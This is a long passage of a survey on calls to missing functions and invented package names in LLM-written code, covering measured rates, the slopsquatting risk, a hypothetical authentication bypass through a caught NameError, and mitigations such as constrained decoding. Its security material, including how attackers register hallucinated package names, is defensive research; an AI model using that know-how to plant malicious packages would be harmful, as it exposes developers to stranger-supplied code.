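The strongest models rarely called an undeclared function. GPT-oss 120B did so in three programs and Qwen2.5 14B in 199, a far bigger difference than the one between their shares of errors. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the version trained for code, made this mistake less than half as often as Qwen2.5 14B, even though their shares of errors are nearly the same (7.6% and 8.0%).

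The Qwen2.5-Coder results repeat part of the pattern from CodeGen. The larger model left 40 variables undeclared and the smaller one left 100, but both left about the same number of functions undeclared. These models could write whole programs, so a ban on defining helper functions later in the code can't explain the undeclared functions. GPT-oss 120B is larger still but doesn't fit the pattern, though it also differs from the Qwen models in training and design.

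Chain-of-thought prompting appears to have made undeclared functions more common in C++, where their share of compile errors rose from 6.8% to 12.5%. The researchers attribute such increases to the drop in missing imports, which gives every other kind of error a larger share. But the totals imply that the number of undeclared functions also rose, from 454 to about 740, while undeclared variables stayed at around 400. If the labels are right, reasoning first may have led the models to plan programs with more helper functions and then leave some of them undefined, though the study did not test this.

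### Errors that survive feedback

When a program failed, the models in the original dataset received the test feedback and had up to two more attempts. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether the original error was gone and whether the new program passed all its tests.

Undeclared functions were among the easier errors to remove. After feedback, 13.7% of them remained, compared with 23.6% of undeclared variables, 19.6% of missing imports and 33.7% of mismatched types. This is probably because the compiler identifies the missing function, so the model can define it or stop calling it.

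Removing the error seldom led to a correct program. In 78.4% of the cases with an undeclared function, the error disappeared but the program still failed, and only 7.9% passed every test, compared with 12.4% for missing imports. The researchers suggest that fixing an import takes one local change, while fixing a missing function or variable requires the model to work out how the rest of the program uses it. Programs with missing functions may also have been more likely to be wrong in other ways from the start. The same problem occurred with LlmFix in Python, where removing a NameError often exposed another fault.

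### Most wrong programs fail for other reasons

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, attribute about 78% of incorrect programs to logic errors, where the code runs but gives the wrong result. They sorted failures by the error that Python raised and treated a failed test condition as a logic error. Phantom calls can account for only part of the remaining 22% or so, which covers all other failures, including syntax errors, wrong types, time-outs and every NameError.

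The paper is recent, but its ten models are open code models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 34 billion parameters, such as CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. Other studies of models from that generation found similar results. When ChatGPT failed a LeetCode problem in the study by Arefin and colleagues, its code ran without an error in 60% to 77% of cases for problems older than the training cutoff, and in at least 80% for newer ones. GPT-4's programs for APPS+ failed because of a misunderstanding or faulty logic on 31.3% of the tasks, and because of a missing definition on 0.5%.

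Voronkova and colleagues conclude that static analysis is of little help in predicting whether code is correct. They used Pylint to predict the correctness of programs from five models, and it scored between 51 and 64, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Most wrong programs don't call undefined functions, so these scores don't show that Pylint is bad at finding such calls.

### The models of late 2026

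None of these counts covers the frontier models or coding agents of late 2026. Nogueira and colleagues state that their dataset leaves out the most recent models, and the other studies used even older models.

The low counts for GPT-oss 120B and GPT-4.1-mini suggest that current frontier models, which are much stronger, call missing functions in well under 1% of short, self-contained programs. This is an extrapolation, and newer models have not always done better. Abbassi and colleagues found more unresolved names in GPT-4o's code than in GPT-3.5-turbo's.

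Extending the estimate to large projects would be riskier, because a model there has to call functions from files it may not have read. The closest figure for agents comes from Shan and colleagues, who found that missing functions, classes and similar names affected about 1.4% of SWE-agent's actions. An agent can correct such a mistake before it finishes, so the rate in the code it delivers could be much lower.

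Measuring that rate would take little computing time. Ding and colleagues checked a million completions in a few hours on a single processor thread. For agents, an evaluator could run the same kind of check on the whole project before and after each finished task, and count new undefined functions separately from variables and imports.

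## Missing functions in libraries and packages, and the security risk

Some missing functions are a security risk as well as a bug, depending on who could supply the missing code. Consider three versions of the bucket sort:

1. The program calls `quicksort(bucket)`, which its own file should define. Only someone who can edit the program can add the function, and until then the call fails.
2. The program imports a real library and calls a `quicksort` function that the library doesn't have. Only the library's maintainers can add one, so this call fails too.
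3. The program imports `quicksort` from a package that doesn't exist. A package is a collection of code that programmers install by name, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so a stranger can supply the missing code.

If a language model invents a package name and nobody has published a package under it, the install command fails and the programmer notices. If someone has published one, the command succeeds and that stranger's code can run on the programmer's computer. The program may still work correctly. Security researchers call an invented package a package hallucination, and they call registering such names for malicious purposes slopsquatting.

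Miranda-Pena and colleagues found invented library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. But an attacker normally can't add the missing functions to someone else's library.

Invented packages are hard to count because import statements name modules, and a module can have a different name from its package. For example, `import yaml` requires the package PyYAML. Researchers who look up import names in a list of packages can therefore mistake a valid import for an invented package.

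### The first large count

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples.

The researchers collected package names in three ways. They took names from install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the outputs. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required. Finally, they gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would help with it. They then checked every name against a list of all packages on PyPI or npm.

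Of the 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the list. These included 205,474 different invented names. On average, the three commercial models, all versions of GPT, invented 5.2% of the names they produced, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

These figures are shares of package names, and the models probably gave most of those names in answer to a direct question. The figures don't show how many programs contained an invented package.

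An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model produces it again. To test how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and did not appear at all in 39%. Many invented names therefore recurred consistently, though 81% of the names came from only one of the 16 models tested.

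Most of the invented Python names were not misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were real packages in JavaScript, which suggests that the models sometimes mixed up the two languages.

### Language and model size

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) added Rust to the languages tested and measured the share of answers with at least one invented package. Across 11 models, this share ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%, depending on the language, and averaged 14.73% for JavaScript, 23.14% for Python and 24.74% for Rust.

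The test used only 13 tasks, some of them obscure, such as configuring an old network card. With seven wordings per task and five repeats, each model gave 455 answers per language. The lowest rate, 0.22%, therefore corresponds to a single answer.

JavaScript's low average may partly reflect the size of its registry. npm had about 3.4 million packages, 20 times as many as Rust's registry, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package. That lowers the measured rate even if the package has nothing to do with the task. Python's average may be too high, because the researchers took names from import statements, and a correct import can look like an invented package.

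Larger models generally invented fewer packages (a correlation of −0.54 between size and rate), and so did models with higher HumanEval scores (−0.79). Llama 3.1 was one exception, with an average rate of 15.24% across the three languages for the version with 8 billion parameters and 22.78% for the version with 70 billion.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives clearer evidence that size helps, at least among small models. It tested eight open models in four languages. Within each model family, the larger version's rate of invented packages was 16 to 21 percentage points lower, but every model still invented some. The benefit varied by language. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model had a much lower rate than its 1.3-billion-parameter model in Python (12.6% against 35.6%), but only a slightly lower one in Rust (44.8% against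 49.1%).

### Five newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The first version of the paper, published in May, reported rates of invented packages from 4.62% to 6.10%. In November, Churilov looked up the names in the live registries and revised the rates down by about a fifth, mostly because the first version had counted correct import statements as invented packages.

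The table shows the corrected figures. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Gave no usable code | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
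| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers with an invented package, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Among its answers that contained code, the share was about 3.1% (2.15% ÷ (1 − 0.3151)), which is in the middle of the range for the models tested. Its high refusal rate is not necessarily a sign of caution, because Churilov counted empty answers as refusals and ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

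All five models fall between the best GPT model of 2024 (3.59%) and the GPT average (5.2%) by share of mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out. The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names only from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for package names. The newer models may also have seen the old prompts in training, and stronger models have come out since April.

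### What happens to the invented names

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models at once. Attackers can't register some of the names, including four in a section of npm where only one organisation can publish.

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless, because researchers also register such names to protect users.

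The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, so the study could test whether publishing names attracts attackers. Apparently it didn't, since about 1% of the names in each group were registered (1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others). But the groups were small, and the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries had already removed.

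Churilov concludes that the threat remains, since publishing a package is free and even the model that invented names least often produced 605 different ones. This seems right about the opportunity for attackers, but the study does not show how often programmers have installed malware because a model suggested it.

### Invented names in real conversations

Test prompts may differ from what people ask in practice. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5. In this code, 285 of the 1,984 different Python modules (14.4%) and 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%) did not exist.

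These percentages make the problem look more common than it was for users. They count each module once, so an invented module that appears in one program counts as much as a real one that appears in hundreds. Of the 285 invented modules, 210 appeared only once, and none appeared 50 times or more. Together they appeared at most 3,885 times (210 + 75 × 49) in about 60,000 pieces of Python code, so they affected at most roughly 6% of those pieces, and probably far fewer.

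The researchers then tested five newer open models, including GPT-oss 120B, using only prompts that had originally led to insecure code. In the new output, 47 of 403 Python modules (11.7%) and 21 of 325 JavaScript packages (6.5%) did not exist. These figures give little support to Khanmohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that newer models invent fewer names. The JavaScript share rose, and the narrower choice of prompts means the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

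### When the user asks for something that doesn't exist

In these studies, the models mostly invented the names themselves. A user can also ask for a package that doesn't exist, perhaps after misremembering a name. Krishna and colleagues tested this on a small scale and found that models used a nonexistent package almost twice as often when the prompt named it.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) built a larger test from 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some name a package, standard library function or compiler option that doesn't exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as exactly counting the different items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The test also includes 91 similar requests that do have a solution, for comparison.

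The study tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers and agreed with a human on 94% of a sample of 138.

The models wrote code based on something false in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests. The share of answers with such code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models refused in 31% of answers, and in the remaining 15% they found a valid way to help, such as correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

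The models did worst when an ordinary-looking request named a package that doesn't exist. They wrote code for these packages 94% of the time for npm and 63% of the time for PyPI. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, they used the misspelled name only 14% of the time.

Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical and logical impossibilities. The share of false code fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. Size probably helped less there because a model can learn a well-known theorem from many texts, but few texts say that a particular package doesn't exist.

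DeepSeek V3.2 used nonexistent packages far more often when the prompt named them than when it chose the names itself. In Churilov's study, 2.93% of the JavaScript packages it mentioned were invented. When Dasu and colleagues asked it to use 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, it wrote code for all 22.

### Wording and warnings

The models also wrote false code more often when a request sounded like routine work. The rate was 64% when the request was for an example for internal documentation and 63% when it was part of a service upgrade, compared with 44% for a quick question and 43% for a request from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a boss had rates in between.

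The researchers estimated a gap of 21 percentage points between the documentation wording and the two kinds of question, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap may come from differences between the requests. Adjusting for the type of request did not change the order.

Two thirds of the false answers contained no warning. In another 19%, or about one in ten of all answers to impossible requests, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. These figures are less certain than the others because the judge and the human agreed in only 67% of cases on how the model had behaved.

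Warnings were more common among the better models. They appeared in 29% of the false answers from the three models with the lowest rates, but in only 4% of those from the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it. This is plausible, but a comparison of different models can't show how any one of them learned. Similarly, Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024 that three of four models could usually recognise their own invented packages if asked directly whether they were real.

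About 47% of the false answers installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. Another 43% used only real functions and would run, but a comment, a name or the explanation was wrong about what the code did.

The benchmark leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, which may refuse more often.

### When the name belongs to a real package

Looking up a package before installing it shows only that the package exists. Spracklen explains in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, that once an attacker publishes a package under an invented name, the registry lists it like any other.

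The lookup can also mislead when no attacker is involved. Dasu and colleagues describe how MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package for reading files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is a machine learning tool from 2015. The install command would succeed, but the code would probably fail later, when it called a function that the package doesn't have.

The risk is greater when a coding agent installs packages by itself, because a person may never see their names. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that a missing package can stop an agent's work, while a malicious one can run inside the agent's environment, steal data and reach other systems. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

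### A missing security check

Invented packages can also end up in code meant to protect users. In one answer, MiniMax-M3 gave instructions for a nonexistent package, which it attributed to Microsoft, that was supposed to remove dangerous code from web pages.

A phantom call can weaken security even if no attacker publishes anything. The following example is hypothetical, and none of the studies above documents a real incident of this kind. It shows a web server function that deletes a user's account on request. At login, the server gives each user a secret string called a token, which the browser sends back with every request. The function returns 200 for success or 401, the standard code for an unauthorised request.

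```
 1  accounts = {"ana": "ana@example.org"}
 2
 3  def delete_account(request):
 4      token = request.get("token")
 5      if token is None:
 6          return 401
 7      if not validate_token(token):
 8          return 401
 9      del accounts[request["name"]]
10      return 200
```

Nothing defines `validate_token`. If a request has no token, line 6 rejects it, and the phantom call on line 7 never runs. If a request has any token, even a valid one, line 7 raises a NameError before the account is deleted. Most web frameworks would report a server error and continue with the next request. The bug is inconvenient but safe, because nobody can delete an account.

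Now suppose the programmer, or the model, wants the server to keep working when the token check is temporarily unavailable, and replaces lines 7 to 10 with these:

```
 7      try:
 8          if not validate_token(token):
 9              return 401
10      except Exception:
11          print("could not check token")
12      del accounts[request["name"]]
13      return 200
```

Line 8 still raises a NameError, but line 10 catches it. The program prints a message, continues to line 12 and deletes the account. Anyone can now delete any account by sending a made-up token.

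The result depends on what the handler does. If line 11 returned 401 instead of printing a message, the server would refuse every request.

| Request | No handler | Handler returns 401 | Handler continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Made-up token | Error, account kept | Refused | Account deleted |
| Valid token | Error, account kept | Refused | Account deleted |

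The dangerous version is also the hardest to notice. A programmer would probably test the function once without a token and once with a valid one, and both tests would pass. Only a test with a made-up or expired token would reveal the problem. The other two versions fail immediately when tested with a valid token.

A handler that catches only expected errors, such as a lost connection, would not catch the NameError, so the account would be safe. A linter would report the undefined name in every version.

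If the program instead imported `validate_token` from an invented package at the top of the file, the server would normally fail to start. But if a stranger had published a package under that name, the server would start, and the stranger's function would receive every user's token and determine which ones were accepted.

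## Preventing and repairing calls to missing functions

Developers can show the model which functions exist before it generates code, block names that don't refer to anything while it generates, or have the missing function written afterwards. Which of these helps depends on the cause. For example, the bucket sort's `quicksort` doesn't exist anywhere, so showing the model existing code wouldn't supply it.

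### Showing the model the project's functions

A tool can show the model the project's functions so that it doesn't have to guess their names. Most projects are too big to include in full, so the tool has to choose what to show. The 50 Python projects sampled in *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali, 2024) averaged 488,635 tokens each, almost four times what GPT-4 could process at once.

In a preliminary study, Eghbali took 50 short functions from ten projects, removed their bodies and had a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen write new ones. Thirteen answers were right. In 22 of the 37 wrong answers, or 44% of all the tasks, the model omitted or misused at least one function or similar feature that the original used. That figure includes answers in which the model rewrote a function's logic instead of calling it, so it is not a rate of phantom calls.

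De-Hallucinator, the tool that came out of this work, relies on the fact that an invented name often resembles the right one. It uses the model's wrong answer as a search query:

1. Before any request, the tool lists the project's functions, classes and attributes, with their parameters and descriptions.
2. The model writes a first answer. In the paper's example, a function called `search` should return the most relevant documents, and the model sorts them by `x.score`, which doesn't exist.
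3. A smaller model converts each line of the answer and each entry on the list into a series of numbers, so that similar pieces of code get similar numbers. The tool picks the entries closest to the answer. Here it finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, a function in another file.
4. The tool adds up to 20 such entries to the top of the prompt as comments and asks the model again. The model now calls `relevance`.
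5. The tool can repeat steps 3 and 4, up to three rounds in total.

A search based on the unfinished code alone found only `find_by_keyword`, a function that the code already used.

Eghbali tested four models on filling 440 gaps in real Python files where a call to one of the project's own functions had been removed. With De-Hallucinator, the share of calls that matched the original exactly, including the arguments, rose from 8.3% to 13.4% for the model that gained most and from 4.8% to 5.9% for the one that gained least. These shares are low partly because the test left out every gap that a model had filled correctly without help. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the score counts the best of De-Hallucinator's answers.

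The search was the weak point. In a sample of 20 tasks per model, with 22 to 25 calls, it put the right entry in the prompt only three to six times. A first answer that had little to do with the right one made a poor query.

Listing a project's functions took at most 80 seconds, and each search took less than a quarter of a second. The model also has to answer up to four times instead of once, which adds more overhead than the listing and searching.

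Eghbali acknowledges that De-Hallucinator can't help when a programmer calls a function they plan to write later. For the bucket sort, it would search the project for something like `quicksort` and add the closest match, even if it had nothing to do with sorting.

### When documentation makes things worse

Irrelevant additions to a prompt can make a model significantly worse at calling functions correctly. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured this with CloudAPIBench, 622 Python tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt stops just before the call. An answer is valid if it calls the right function with arguments that the function accepts.

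The researchers also counted how often each function's name appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They classed functions that appeared at most 10 times as rare and those that appeared more than 100 times as common. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.66% of the common functions but only 38.58% of the rare ones. For the rare functions, just over half of its invalid calls, or about a third of all its calls, named a function that doesn't exist.

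To add documentation, the researchers had the model write a call, searched for documentation of functions with similar names, put the result in the prompt and asked again. They made the search return the wrong function's documentation half the time to imitate an imperfect search tool. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls.

| Documentation | Rare functions | Medium | Common functions |
|---|---|---|---|
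| None | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% |
| Always added | 47.94% | 53.33% | 54.63% |
| Added only when needed | 55.43% | 82.00% | 94.15% |

Always adding documentation helped with rare functions, which the model knew little about, but it also broke many calls that the model would otherwise have got right. For StarCoder2-3B, a much smaller model, documentation hurt calls to common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

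To decide whether the model needs help, the method in the last row checks the model's first answer. It adds documentation only if the function isn't on a list of all the real functions or if the model gave any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. For GPT-4o, this happened in 3.41% of the tasks with common functions and 50.56% of those with rare ones. Checking the list is a simple form of name resolution, which the tool can do before anyone runs the code.

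With a search that always found the right function, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 41.80% to 88.75%. This added an average of 685 tokens to each prompt. Giving only the function's name and arguments took 53 tokens and did almost as well (86.82%), while the name alone raised the share to 52.73%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the arguments, since a model that knows a function's name can still call it incorrectly.

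### Giving the model a complete list

If there are only a few functions, a developer can list them all. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, did this with FuncBenchGen, which generates puzzles that a model solves by calling functions in the right order. The model requests one or more calls at a time instead of writing a program, and the software runs them and returns the results. The functions have random names, such as `func_yep`, so the model can't know them from training.

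The seven models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never requested a function that wasn't on the list. This mistake made up 2.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 0.0% of the errors by each of the other six. Those six made about 41,000 errors in total, so even allowing for rounding, fewer than 20 involved a nonexistent function.

The models still failed at many of the puzzles. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of those that required five functions and 15% of those that required 20. Most errors occurred when a model used a value before obtaining it from an earlier call.

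A list of allowed functions works less well when it conflicts with habits from training. *Function-constrained Program Synthesis* (Hajali and Budvytis, 2023) tested GPT-4 on HumanEval problems that it had to solve using only 21 supplied functions. These did the same jobs as common Python functions under new names, so `len` became `get_length`. The prompt banned the originals, but GPT-4 called at least one function from outside the list in 42.7% of its solutions. Most of these were probably ordinary Python functions, as the researchers suggest, in which case the calls would have worked. But the result shows that an instruction in the prompt doesn't reliably control which function names a model uses.

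### Blocking names during generation

A stricter method is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing certain names. The software running the model sets the probability of some tokens to zero before it picks the next one.

*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to names that follow a dot. Suppose a model is writing line 8 of the bucket sort and has written `bucket = bucket.` so far. Generation pauses at the dot while a static analysis tool works out what `bucket` is, as a code editor does when it suggests completions. The tool finds that it is a list and returns the names of list methods, such as `append`, `extend`, `reverse` and `sort`. The software then allows a token only if it begins one of these names, or if it completes one and adds a character that can't be part of a name, such as an opening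 bracket.

| Possible next token | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `quick` | No | No list method starts this way |
| `so` | Yes | It begins `sort` |
| `sort(` | Yes | It completes `sort` and adds a bracket |
| `sorted` | No | Lists have no method with this name |

If the model picks `so`, the only ending left is `rt`, and the software repeats the test for the next token. Once the name is complete, the software stops restricting tokens until the next dot.

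The program can still be wrong. In this example the model would probably write `bucket = bucket.sort()`. That method exists, but it sorts the list in place and returns `None`, so `bucket` would hold `None` and line 9 would fail with a TypeError.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 1,420 functions from 100 Java projects. They gave each model six attempts per task and measured how often at least one attempt compiled.

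| Model | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 52.43% | 65.37% |
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 59.97% | 73.03% |
| SantaCoder, with code from other files in the prompt | 66.39% | 78.14% |
| text-davinci-003, 175 billion | 62.66% | 74.26% |

With blocking, code from even the smallest model compiled more often than code from text-davinci-003 did without it. Blocking also helped when the prompt already contained relevant code from other files, so blocking and adding that code seem to prevent partly different errors.

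The restriction starts only after a dot, so it would not stop a plain call such as `quicksort(bucket)`. It also depends on analyzing an unfinished program, and that analysis can suggest wrong names or leave out right ones. Finally, the developer needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell model access often limit.

### Checking every name

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extend the idea to plain names and types. Their tool works with a large part of TypeScript and checks each token like this:

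1. The software picks a token in the usual way.
2. A checker determines whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a valid program.
3. If it could, the software adds the token. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks another, without running the model again.
4. The software lets the model stop only when the program is valid as it stands.

In one of the paper's examples, the unfinished program ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. The checker rejects the token `ber` because it would turn the name into `number`, which the program hasn't declared. It also rejects a comma, because `parseInt` needs text and `num` is a number. It accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

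Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the number that failed to compile fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Fixing every grammar error would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. These figures cover all compile errors and do not separate out undefined functions.

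Far fewer programs became correct than began to compile. On HumanEval, the number of Gemma 2 27B's programs that didn't compile fell from 15 to 2, but its share of correct answers rose only from 69.5% to 71.2%. The researchers applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile without it, so those programs also got a second attempt, which might have fixed some of them even without the constraint.

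The constraint was more useful for repair. The researchers gave each model programs that didn't compile, together with the compiler's message. CodeLlama 34B tried to repair 292 such programs on HumanEval, and the constraint reduced the number that still didn't compile from 153 to 48. Across all models, the constraint increased the number of correct repairs by 37% on average.

The main difficulty is building the checker. An ordinary compiler won't work, because it is designed to check finished programs and would reject almost every unfinished one. One such checker took more than 11,000 lines of code and supports only part of TypeScript.

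### Why blocking undefined names also blocks helpers

A rule against undefined names would block phantom calls, but it would also stop a model from calling a helper that it was about to write.

Let *L* be the set of programs that a checker accepts. While the model is writing, the checker has to compare the text so far with the set of possible beginnings:

*L*ᵖ = { *s* : there is some *s*′ for which *s* followed by *s*′ is in *L* }

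The software may add a token only if the result is still in *L*ᵖ. Which calls this blocks depends on how *L* treats functions defined later in the program.

Mündler and colleagues' software accepts a call only if the function's definition has already begun. It would block `bucket = quicksort(` after the first seven lines of the bucket sort, because none of those lines begins a definition of `quicksort`. The model would have to use something like Python's `sorted` or define `quicksort` before that line. But both TypeScript and Python allow a program to define the function further down, so the rule excludes many programs that would work.

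If *L* includes those programs, the text up to `quicksort(` is a valid beginning, because the definition could still follow. The same is true of any other invented function name, so the checker can no longer block a phantom call when the model writes it. It can only prevent the model from ending the program while a function is still undefined. Neither paper tests this version. It would rule out phantom calls in every program that the model finished, but the model might reach its length limit first, or write a useless function to satisfy the rule.

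### Writing the missing function next

A tool can have the model write a missing function instead of blocking the call to it. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes Python programs that control robots, and it may call functions that don't exist. The software finds these calls in the program's syntax tree and prompts the model to write the missing functions, then does the same for any missing functions that the new code calls.

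The bucket sort would go through this loop as follows:

1. The model writes `bucket_sort`, with the call to `quicksort` on line 8.
2. The name check from the section on static analysis finds one missing function, `quicksort`.
3. The software asks the model for `quicksort` and includes the code that calls it. That code shows that the function takes a list of numbers and should return a list.
4. The model writes `quicksort`, which calls another new function, `partition`.
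5. The check now reports `partition`, and the software asks for that.
6. The model writes `partition` using only what Python provides. The check finds nothing missing, and the loop ends.

The new functions could look like this:

```
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return items
    smaller, larger = partition(items[1:], items[0])
    return quicksort(smaller) + [items[0]] + quicksort(larger)

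def partition(items, pivot):
    smaller = [x for x in items if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in items if x >= pivot]
    return smaller, larger
```

The software has to insert the missing functions above line 14, where the program first needs them. The third list then comes out as 0.07, 0.42, 0.45. This takes one extra request to the model for each missing function, and the software needs to limit the number of requests in case every new function calls another missing one.

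With this method, the robotics researchers' model solved 39.8% of the problems in HumanEval. Codex had solved 28.8% a year earlier, but the researchers used a newer version of Codex, so the method accounts for only part of the difference.

An incorrect helper function can break the code that depends on it. FunCoder, which Jingchang Chen and colleagues presented in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024), tries to prevent this. The model splits a task into functions and writes several versions of each. The software runs the versions on the same inputs and keeps the one whose results agree most with the others. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, FunCoder beat earlier methods by an average of 9.8% on four benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP. This figure combines the gains from splitting up the task and comparing versions. Comparing versions doesn't help if most of them share the same mistake.

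Having the model write the missing function works best when the function's name and use make clear what it should do, as with quicksort. If the name is a misspelling of an existing function's name, the model adds a second function that does the same job, perhaps differently. If the program should have imported the function from elsewhere in the project, the model writes its own version, which may not match the real one.

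This could be dangerous for a security check such as `validate_token` from the previous section. The call shows that the function takes a token and returns true or false, but not how the server issues tokens. A model might write a function that accepts any token of the right length. The NameError and the linter's warning would disappear, but the server would accept made-up tokens. The original program was safer, because it crashed before deleting anything.

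### Adding a helper after a failed attempt

In *Code as Policies*, the model's calls determine which helpers are needed. Hajali and Budvytis instead wait until a program fails its tests. A model is then given the task and the failed program, and writes one new function that might help. The software adds this function to the list of permitted functions, and the model that wrote the program tries again.

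GPT-3.5 solved 71.3% of HumanEval without restrictions and 65.8% when the prompt limited it to the 21 renamed functions. The restricted model solved 73.1% with helpers written by GPT-4 and 72.5% with helpers written by GPT-3.5 itself.

Some of this gain could come from the second attempt alone. A stricter comparison uses 19 problems that GPT-3.5 had failed even after three attempts, both with and without the restriction. It solved eight with GPT-4's helpers and two with its own. So a helper can help where repeated attempts don't, but the samples are small, and much of the benefit may have come from the stronger model.

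Extra helper functions sometimes lowered performance. A human expert wrote one function for each of eight other failed problems, and GPT-3.5 solved all eight when it received only the matching function. It solved about half when it received all eight functions for each problem. Irrelevant documentation similarly lowered performance on CloudAPIBench.

The method also needs tests that show when a program has failed. Hajali and Budvytis used the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new task wouldn't have.

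### An empty class for a name that kept coming back

Changing the surrounding code is sometimes easier than changing the model's output. In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025) had models write new parts for XLB, a Python library that simulates fluids. The models kept importing `PeriodicBC`, a class that XLB doesn't have. The name refers to periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves one side of the simulated area comes back in on the other. The researchers suspect that the models learned the name from other physics libraries.

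The researchers first added "You cannot import PeriodicBC from src/boundary_conditions.py" to the instructions, but the models imported it anyway. So the researchers added an empty class called `PeriodicBC` to the library, and the error disappeared.

An empty class was probably safe here because XLB uses periodic boundaries by default, which left the class with nothing to do. If the default had been different, the program would have run without an error but simulated the wrong boundaries.

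Rules did work for some similar mistakes. The models stopped importing `jmp`, a library that wasn't installed, after being told not to. But they kept using a variable called `omega` before giving it a value, despite a rule against it, until it was renamed `freq_val`. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred, so it isn't clear how general these fixes are.

### Agents that compile and test their own code

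Wu and colleagues also tested a system that runs its own code. One model wrote the new part of the library and a test script, and another checked the mathematics. The software then ran the script and sent any error message to a model that rewrote the code, repeating this until the script ran without errors. The researchers tried this ten times for each of four tasks with each of three models: o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

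The loop and the fixes above removed most errors that Python reports, which would include calls to missing functions. But only 69 of the 120 attempts produced a correct result. Most of the others ran without an error but did the wrong thing. For example, some programs applied the boundary conditions to the wrong sides of the simulated area, and only three of the 30 attempts at that task succeeded.

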